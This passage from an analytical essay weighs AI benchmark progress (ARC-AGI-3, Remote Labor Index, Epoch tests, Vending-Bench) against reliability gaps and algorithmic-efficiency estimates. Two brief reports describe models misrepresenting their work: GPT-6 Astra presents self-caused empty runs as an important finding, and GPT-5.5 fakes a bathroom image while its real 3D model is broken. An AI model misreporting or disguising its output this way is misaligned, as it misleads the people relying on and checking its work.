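As of March 2026, language models without training in reasoning still scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first to make real progress on it. When the foundation behind the tests launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, pure language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in the single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). Margondai and colleagues reported that human participants succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. By November 2026, the best model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

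ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and has a set of permitted actions, but gets no rules or stated goal. It has to experiment to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan. The games require only basic concepts, so years of reading give little advantage. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI.

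The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system gets 100% if it completes every level with no more actions than the human baseline.

The table shows the best score for each family of models in 2026. In the standard setup, the software discards the model's reasoning after each action, except for any notes the model writes. The developer's own setup keeps the reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long. Most of the scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal reported the standard scores for October and November.

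| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Best at launch | – | 0.26% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
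| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, two months after GPT-5.6, a model of the same general kind, scored under 8% in July. GPT-5.6 had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2, so its low score had looked like good evidence that language models lacked something needed to work out a new world by acting in it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one run with the developer's setup, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

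Some of this ability was already present in the older models. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built scaffolding that made a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 scored 13% in the standard setup and 95% with this scaffolding, with the same weights. Games that scored below 80 got a second run at a higher reasoning setting, and the better result counted. The same month, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributed a smaller improvement to preserving the model's reasoning and compressing old context.

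People disagreed about which setup was fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the software around a model as well as the model, while the foundation wanted to test every company's models under the same conditions. The developer's setup is more relevant to predicting who reaches AGI first, because companies would use the model that way. The gap between the setups is also relevant to Byrnes's argument. GPT-6.2 lost 30 points when it had to rely on its own notes, even within a single short game. Its context contained what it had learned, and its notes preserved only part of that.

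GPT-6 Astra's notes are still interesting because the model invented terms and then used them. It devised a shorthand for each game, with symbols for the mechanisms it had discovered, and wrote plans such as extending one arm to length 3 before retracting another to length 2. With a code interpreter, it built a small library for a maze game, starting with navigation and then adding separate programs for combat and for moving guards. The model built on what it had already learned without any change to its weights. Byrnes could reply that every part was familiar. He says a person can picture a pink fuzzy microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium of bunnies without learning anything new, because each piece is already in their mind.

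Around the release of ARC-AGI-3, when even the best models scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This emphasises learning more than defining AGI as the ability to do all human cognitive work. When GPT-6 Astra passed the test, the foundation called it meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed too. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed the model's use of explicit symbols, which he had recommended for years, but asked how robust the ability was and predicted trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

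ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence so far that a gap that looks like a missing mechanism can be patched. It shows this for learning that takes a few hundred moves, with rules a short program can express. It is much weaker evidence about learning over months, because no game lasts that long and each one starts from scratch.

### Children, models and the amount of data

Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by age 13, or about 21,000 a day. Margondai and colleagues estimate that language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many words, and report that models trained on only as much text as a child encounters rarely match those trained on far more. Children learn more from each word, which suggests that the brain has a better learning method.

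But the comparison leaves out that a child also sees, touches and moves, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while the model starts from random numbers and has only text. A trained model may also learn something new with less experience than a person needs, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC games. Byrnes attributes much of models' success at work to the breadth of their experience. He estimates that a person would have to read day and night for 100 years to cover as much code as a model is trained on, and believes such a person could do METR's eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new.

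Small models provide a cleaner comparison because they start with almost no knowledge. In early 2026, Vakde trained a transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the examples in the test puzzles but not their answers (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Training took an hour and a half on one gaming chip, and the model scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December another model trained from scratch, with only 76 million weights, had scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Transformers can therefore learn at least one narrow kind of puzzle from far less data than language models use, and their efficiency is improving.

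A thousandfold disadvantage in data matters little in a field that people have written about for centuries, but a lot in a new field or in a company whose methods nobody has written down. If a model trained on a child's 100 million words matched a 13-year-old's command of language, critics who regard the inefficiency as fundamental should reconsider. Defenders should worry if models kept needing thousands of examples to learn an unfamiliar trade that an apprentice picks up from dozens.

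### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers could run Byrnes's linear algebra experiment, but they would have to remove the subject from the training data, along with the physics, statistics and computer science that depend on it, and pay to train a large model on what was left. If the model could then read linear algebra textbooks and prove results that weren't in them, his claim that understanding must be in the weights would be wrong. If it failed but succeeded after brief further training on the same books, language models would need weight updates, which developers already know how to make. If it still failed after that training, that would be strong evidence of a missing mechanism.

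ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, will also include tasks that need new ideas. But the disagreement about continual learning is mainly about how long a learner can keep improving, so a test would have to last for months. Researchers could give the same unfamiliar job to three learners: a language model that keeps notes, a copy whose weights they also update, and a person. Every month they would give each learner new problems that depend on earlier work. Byrnes expects the person to keep improving after the model with notes has levelled off. The updated copy's result matters most for the race, because if it kept pace with the person, the companies that now build language models could add continual learning and keep their lead.

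## Performance in real work and the difficulty of the last gaps

A language model could do nearly every part of a job and still need supervision because it gets a few parts wrong. The last mile is the gap between a system that mostly works and one that people can rely on without checking it. If closing that gap takes longer than all the progress before it, rising test scores make AGI look nearer than it is, and a challenger such as brain-derived AI has more time to catch up.

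### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a job has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job. If mistakes are independent, the system completes the job with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10-step job | 100-step job | 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
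| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above, an improvement engineers call "adding a nine". A system with the lower error rate has the same chance of success on a job ten times as long.

Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on computer vision for self-driving cars for five years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that each nine of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on) takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he guessed that his team got through two or three during his time there. By this rule, progress seems to slow even when engineers work at a steady pace, because the first nine adds 90 percentage points and the fourth adds only 0.09. But the rule also limits how much work remains after the demonstration, since a job that needs four nines should take about four times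 as much work in total as the demonstration did.

The pace differs between fields. METR's time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, which in this arithmetic adds one nine of reliability a year. But METR measures them at a 50% success rate, and they are far shorter at higher success rates. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord in which METR's data fit a constant risk of failure throughout a task. If that is right, a model with a 27-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about 23 minutes.

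The formula underestimates the reliability of systems that notice and fix their own mistakes. If a system gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its errors, its reliability per step rises to 99.9%.

### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory after the seal in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). In the theory's simplest form, the value of a product depends on the qualities of the tasks involved in making it, multiplied together (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ), so one botched task can waste excellent work on the others.

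An AI that always succeeds at nine of a job's ten tasks but manages the tenth only 5% of the time will complete 5% of the jobs. If developers raise its success rate on the tenth task to 90%, it will complete 90% of them. But if the AI succeeds at each of the other nine tasks 80% of the time, the same improvement raises the share of jobs it completes from under 1% to only 12%. Kremer's model therefore predicts a long period in which improving an AI's abilities hardly increases the number of jobs it finishes, followed by a sharp rise.

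Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They expect AI to speed up economic growth, but only gradually, because the tasks people still do limit total output even when machines do most of the work. For example, if a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and AI does nine of them instantly, a worker can finish ten jobs in the time one used to take. Further improvement in those nine tasks can't raise that number.

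Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a gap of this kind in programming. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would produce that 30% if writing code had taken 36% of the time behind a release, and design, review and testing were as slow as before. The two figures are therefore compatible, but this calculation doesn't establish the cause of the gap. Some of the extra code may have been less useful.

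### The case of self-driving cars

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over about 140 miles of desert, and the best one got about seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course.

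Forecasters took such jumps as a sign that ordinary driving would soon follow. Google began its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be using the cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the following year. Google's project, by then called Waymo, first opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, 25 years after the minivan's trip, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

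California's reports on test cars give a rough measure of the pace. A person had to take over from Google's cars once every 1,244 miles in 2015 and once every 13,219 miles in 2019, a roughly tenfold improvement, or one nine, in four years. Companies had some freedom in deciding what to report and where to test, but the figures fit Karpathy's account. The standard was also very high, since American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles people drive.

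Waymo did cross the gap, so it would have been wrong to infer from the missed deadlines that the approach could never work. In February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

Both sides of the argument over language models can use this history. Waymo improved one programme for more than a decade, replacing parts of it with newer methods, and no brain-derived driver overtook it in that time. But Waymo also made the job easier by running its cars in areas it has mapped in detail and having remote staff advise cars that get stuck. A company can sell a useful service this way, but AGI would have to handle the difficult cases too. Most office work, however, needs far less reliability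 than driving, because someone can usually correct a mistake before it hurts anyone.

### Tests of whole paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index measures how much of this gap language models have closed in freelance work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index contains 240 completed projects, chosen from those collected from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A typical project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The percentage of projects that pass is the automation rate.

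The best agent at launch in late 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) describes comparisons by Anthropic in which Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. The best score doubled about every three months, which can't go on for long because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

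Changes to the test setup caused part of the earlier rise. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and $50 ($150 for Fable 5). A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. Even so, Fable 5 made mistakes that a client would notice. When asked to remodel an engagement ring with a different stone, it produced attractive images of a ring with crude prongs.

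A score of 41.3% is well short of 90%, Karpathy's first nine, so the index has so far measured early progress more than the difficulty of the last gaps. People wouldn't score 100% either, because the designers chose projects of professional quality and a second freelancer would sometimes do worse than the first. Without a score for these second freelancers, nobody knows how far 41.3% is from human level.

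The Center for AI Safety also found in the index that agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly on projects that took people longer. This is surprising, because the rate should fall if small errors steadily build up. Models quickly finished some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. For this mixture of work, Kremer's weak links explain failure better than pⁿ does, because the models fail when a project needs something they are bad at, however short the project is.

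Checking is one of those weaknesses. The center built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models' work matched people's. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, so at most 35% of the work it accepted was good enough. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge can only discover this by opening the 3D file in the right program, and current agents are still poor at using such programs. It is therefore hard to gain an extra nine of reliability from self-checking in the work where the models are weak.

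Research work has a similar gap. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning studies (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that employees have to meet. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

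That kind of mistake is worse than a typing error, because everything built on the false finding is wrong too. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these newer models also fell short of the employee standard in November. But the test makes progress look slower than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. For example, Epoch dropped a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to succeed on the first try most of the time, and now partly automates that step.

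Even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't be enough for AGI. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or waiting months to see a result. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index and two similar tests to accompany real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

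### Running a business and working in a home

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, lasts longer than most freelance projects. An agent has to run a vending machine for months, buying stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Margondai and colleagues report that in the first version, from 2025, every model had some runs that collapsed into loops it couldn't escape. These failures showed no clear relation to whether the context window was full, so a longer window might not have prevented them.

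Later models lasted much longer. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in the second version of Vending-Bench, although Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. More reasoning doesn't always help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at its "high" effort setting rather than at the maximum. These results are evidence of steadier behaviour over months, but the simulation has few surprises, and running a vending machine is much simpler than running the billion-dollar company in Byrnes's example.

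Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. Some of these failures are mechanical, such as dropping a plate because of a weak gripper, and have little bearing on AGI, which concerns cognitive work. Others show that the robot lacks a relevant ability, such as working out where the plates go in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Progress in simulation has been much faster. Hinchcliffe reports that in Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which has an AI control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically for robots and improved at tasks it hadn't been explicitly trained on. A simulated cloth or cable may behave more predictably than a real one,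 so the household figure is still the better guide to reliability in a home.

### Missing ability or slow adoption

People who expect language models to reach AGI soon can argue that economic results may also lag behind test scores because companies are slow to use what the models can already do. Companies have to rearrange work, decide who is responsible for mistakes and learn which tasks to hand over.

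Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But in a late 2025 Pew survey cited by Margondai and colleagues, only 21% of American workers said they did at least some of their work with AI. Handing over part of a job requires more trust than asking a chatbot a quick question.

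In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans explains why that trust can lag behind ability. He compares a model's knowledge to the pillars of a bridge, with weak planks between them. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into a model's weak areas more often than an average over areas suggests. A person who can't tell which spans are safe may sensibly stay off the bridge, although much of it would hold.

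In Gans's model, doubling the number of pillars cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walker's distance is still on the longer ones. More scale therefore improves the system everywhere but leaves it just as uneven. Developers of language models can reduce the unevenness, because they can learn from customers' complaints where the long spans are and add training there. The theory therefore fits a company that studies its failures less well than one that scales up blindly.

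Slow adoption may explain much of the disappointing economic data, including some of the gap between coding and releases. It can't explain the models' poor results on the Remote Labor Index or Epoch's tests, where the testers gave them the whole job and judged the result. There, the models either lacked the ability or had it but the setup failed to bring it out.

Missing abilities can appear suddenly, however, and so can the financial reason to use them. At the full budget of $150 per project and a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result from Fable 5 would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. At a 41.3% success rate and the same budget, the cost would fall to about $360. These figures leave out the expense of finding the good results, but they show how four months of progress could make an uneconomical system worth buying. An economist looking only at sales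 would see almost none, followed by a sudden increase.

### Whether the challenger has a last mile too

Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would avoid most of this work. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that many economists expect people to do the research and engineering needed for AI to enter each new line of business, while many people who expect language models to become AGI think other AIs will do it. Byrnes expects that nobody will have to. The world's 8 billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person can learn industrial design, or learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, without needing a new one.

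On this view, the last gains in reliability take language models a long time because they don't keep learning on the job, a memory problem that the experiments on learning left unsolved. A new employee who gets 90% of steps right at first and halves their error rate every month reaches 99.9% in about seven months, without an engineer having to find and fix each fault. A language model with frozen weights can make the same mistake in the seventh month as in the first, unless its notes prevent it.

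Driving is a good test of the claim because both people and machines have learned it. Many American states require teenagers to complete about 50 hours of supervised practice, or roughly 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, before its service opened to everyone in Phoenix. Even allowing for a teenager's 16 years of experience with the physical world, a brain reaches an acceptable standard with far less driving.

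But newly licensed teenagers are not yet as reliable as adult drivers. Drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Some of this comes from recklessness, which an AI might not share, and the rest from inexperience. Learning on the job makes the last gap in reliability easier to close, but it still takes time, and somebody has to tolerate the learner's mistakes in the meantime. Byrnes could answer that an AI would practise in simulation at high speed and pass what it learned to every copy. That works for jobs with quick feedback, but a farmer gets only one harvest a year from most fields, and a manager may need two years to find out whether a new hire was a good choice.

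People would also demand proof that any kind of AI is safe. In 2016 the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. A brain-like AI could learn to drive in two weeks and would still face this test, because safety officials have a record of how human drivers turn out but would have none for a new kind of machine. The need for proof would delay the use of brain-like AI without delaying its arrival. Byrnes similarly predicts that it will probably reach superintelligence before anyone deploys it widely.

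The first working version of the algorithm might also have weak parts. If the brain depends on 20 separate innovations, as one of Byrnes's commenters imagined, and researchers got each one 90% right, multiplying those fractions as Kremer does gives 12% of the full performance. Nobody knows whether the parts of a brain multiply like this. People recover surprisingly well from many brain injuries, which suggests that some parts can make up for others. Still, the human brain shows only that a finished design can learn almost any job, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to finish it.

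Language models have come closer to Byrnes's picture of one design for every job. The same Fable 5 setup attempted ring design, tree-surgery advertisements and floor plans without separate engineering for each project, and Fable 5.2 both writes software and controls robots. But these models still do not improve over seven months as the employee did.

In the earlier worked example, the challenger had a 16% chance of winning against language models five years from AGI. Suppose closing the last gaps adds five years to the time language models need. If the challenger has no such delay, its chance rises to 33%. If it is also delayed by five years, its chance stays at 16%, because the time available for the discovery hasn't changed. Driving suggests an outcome in between, with quick learning followed by a slower rise to full reliability. If that slower rise took the challenger two extra years,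 its chance would be 27%.

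## Where past gains came from, and whether new ideas are absorbed

If language models need a new idea to reach AGI, their developers may be able to absorb it while keeping their existing data, hardware and trained models. The head-start argument can still hold however many ideas are absorbed this way. It would fail if a new method replaced language models and made most of those assets unnecessary.

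### Taking a 22,000-fold gain apart

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, so a method that needs a tenth as much computation is a tenfold gain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models by date, training computation and error in predicting text, and its results imply a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

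The researchers began with ablations, in which they put an older component back into a modern network and measured how much more computation the network then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, not the 21.7 times they had predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better training text, raise the total to about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

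Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard design for language models before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. To use a name from the first page on the tenth, it has to keep that name in memory through thousands of updates. A transformer keeps a record of every token in its context and uses a mechanism called attention to retrieve information directly from the relevant ones.

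The other change was a better way to divide training computation between the size of the network and the amount of text. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the network. Under their rule, a hundredfold increase made the network about 29 times larger and the text only 3.5 times longer. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers who trained Chinchilla found that the two should grow equally, which means by a factor of ten each for the same increase.

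Both changes are scale-dependent, which means that the gain varies with the amount of computation. In the case of the transformer, suppose the avoidable part of an LSTM's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ as computation C grows, and the transformer's falls in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, with b larger than a. The transformer's gain over an LSTM trained with computation C is then proportional to

C^(1 − a/b)

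If a is three quarters of b, the exponent is 1/4, so the gain grows tenfold whenever computation grows 10,000-fold. A transformer that is 8 times as efficient as an LSTM in a small experiment would be 80 times as efficient in one with 10,000 times as much computation, even if nobody had improved the transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues saw this in their experiments. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate a total 3,360-fold gain when they extend the trend to the computation of a typical notable model in 2023. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better use of the budget 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. Measured this way, the switch to transformers and the better use of the budget, which both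 depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain.

The conclusions extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Anson Ho, who worked on the original 22,000-fold estimate, pointed out for Epoch AI that the LSTMs in the experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions are about models that used 100,000 times more. The reconstructed total is also 6.5 times smaller than the one it is meant to explain. But Ho accepts the main point, that a measured gain can keep growing because companies buy more chips rather than because they keep inventing better algorithms.

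A single change of architecture accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain, which makes the history of language models look less like steady refinement. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. If so, "improvement of the same general kind" has to include changes as large as the transformer.

### Why estimates of the pace disagree

Byrnes relied on this research in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training at most about ten times more efficient since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. He counts better data, longer context windows, hardware-specific tuning and reinforcement learning separately.

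Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model that Karpathy released. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests that the saving could combine factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for tuning and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses that he chose to give a product of 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

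He wants to know how quickly brain-like AI would mature. He thinks researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they find an approach, and that the small gains since 2018 are modest evidence for this. Christiano made a stronger claim in 2018, when he found it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match that year's AI in three years.

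In 2025 Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was improving efficiency about fourfold a year. He described frequent discoveries that improve it by a factor of 1.2, occasional ones by a factor of 2 and rare ones by a factor of 10. A fourfold annual gain compounds to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes considers "nuts". Some commenters replied that Amodei meant only the current rate, but Byrnes thinks Amodei's description still implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold.

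Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger set is harder to coordinate. If clever programming brings it back to 60%, its engineers may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while an outsider sees only a company with more chips. This could explain part of the gap, although Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei runs a company that trains them.

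The criticism of the 22,000-fold estimate also doesn't apply to Amodei's. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare each new model with the previous year's algorithms instead of with LSTMs. In his invented example, a company uses 10²⁵ operations to train a model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ to train the next one. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. With the 2025 amount of compute, the gain would have been 2.5-fold, so scale-dependence inflates the yearly figure only a little.

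Other estimates are higher still because they include more kinds of improvement. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability, as measured by benchmarks. Ho's own guess is ten times less, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training computation used to reach a level of ability that other models have already reached.

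| Estimate | What counts as progress | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, since 2018 | The core learning algorithm, after the transformer | About 1.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Selected changes to pretraining, including the transformer | About 2.1 |
| Amodei, 2025 | Better architectures and more efficient use of hardware | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | All software, measured by benchmarks | About 6 |
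| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All software, including stages after pretraining | About 10 |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Catching up with an existing level of ability | 16 to 60 |

A developer catching up can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance using 3% of its training computation. Such savings can make the yearly figure for catching up very large without moving the best models closer to AGI.

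Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining errors in December 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the data, he wrote that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in models' capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the best available at the time. He still called computation perhaps the most important resource, because companies also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

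Kaplan and Byrnes can both be right, because Kaplan compares everything Anthropic has learned about building models with the size of its training runs, while Byrnes excludes most of that knowledge. Kaplan also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining error doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Since Gundlach and colleagues measure only pretraining error, their method would miss any gain from reinforcement learning.

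Those gains have been large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining error, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also notes that GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining error than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining error still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

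Progress in pretraining has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the error of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Byrnes made his estimate before most of that acceleration. The new data don't show whether it came from better algorithms, better text or more computation, so they don't yet disprove his estimate.

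### What a new method keeps

Language-model developers own four kinds of assets that a new method might use: training data, trained weights, chips, and the software for training and running models. They can easily absorb an idea that works with all four. The table applies these criteria to six cases.

| New method | Data | Trained weights | Chips | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Kept | Sometimes kept | Kept | Extended |
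| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Kept, with new problems added | Kept | Kept | Extended |
| Long-context methods | Mostly kept | Often kept | Kept | Partly rewritten |
| Hybrids with state-space or recurrent layers | Kept | Partly kept | Kept | Partly rewritten |
| Transformer in place of LSTM | Kept | Lost | Kept | Partly rewritten |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | Not needed for imitation | Lost | Few needed | Mostly new |

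**Mixture-of-experts.** In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of the network into many smaller networks and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it can store a lot without a proportional increase in computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about twofold, and Byrnes allows threefold for DeepSeek's more elaborate version. Developers can also start the experts as copies of layers from an already trained model. Google researchers placed experts between the layers of an LSTM in early 2017, months before the transformer appeared, so the idea has already carried over from one architecture to another.

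**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** is the clearest case of a new idea being absorbed. The nearly identical pretraining errors of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that OpenAI used much the same pretrained model for all three. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though it made answers cost more to produce. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in its index to April 2024, roughly when companies turned to these methods.

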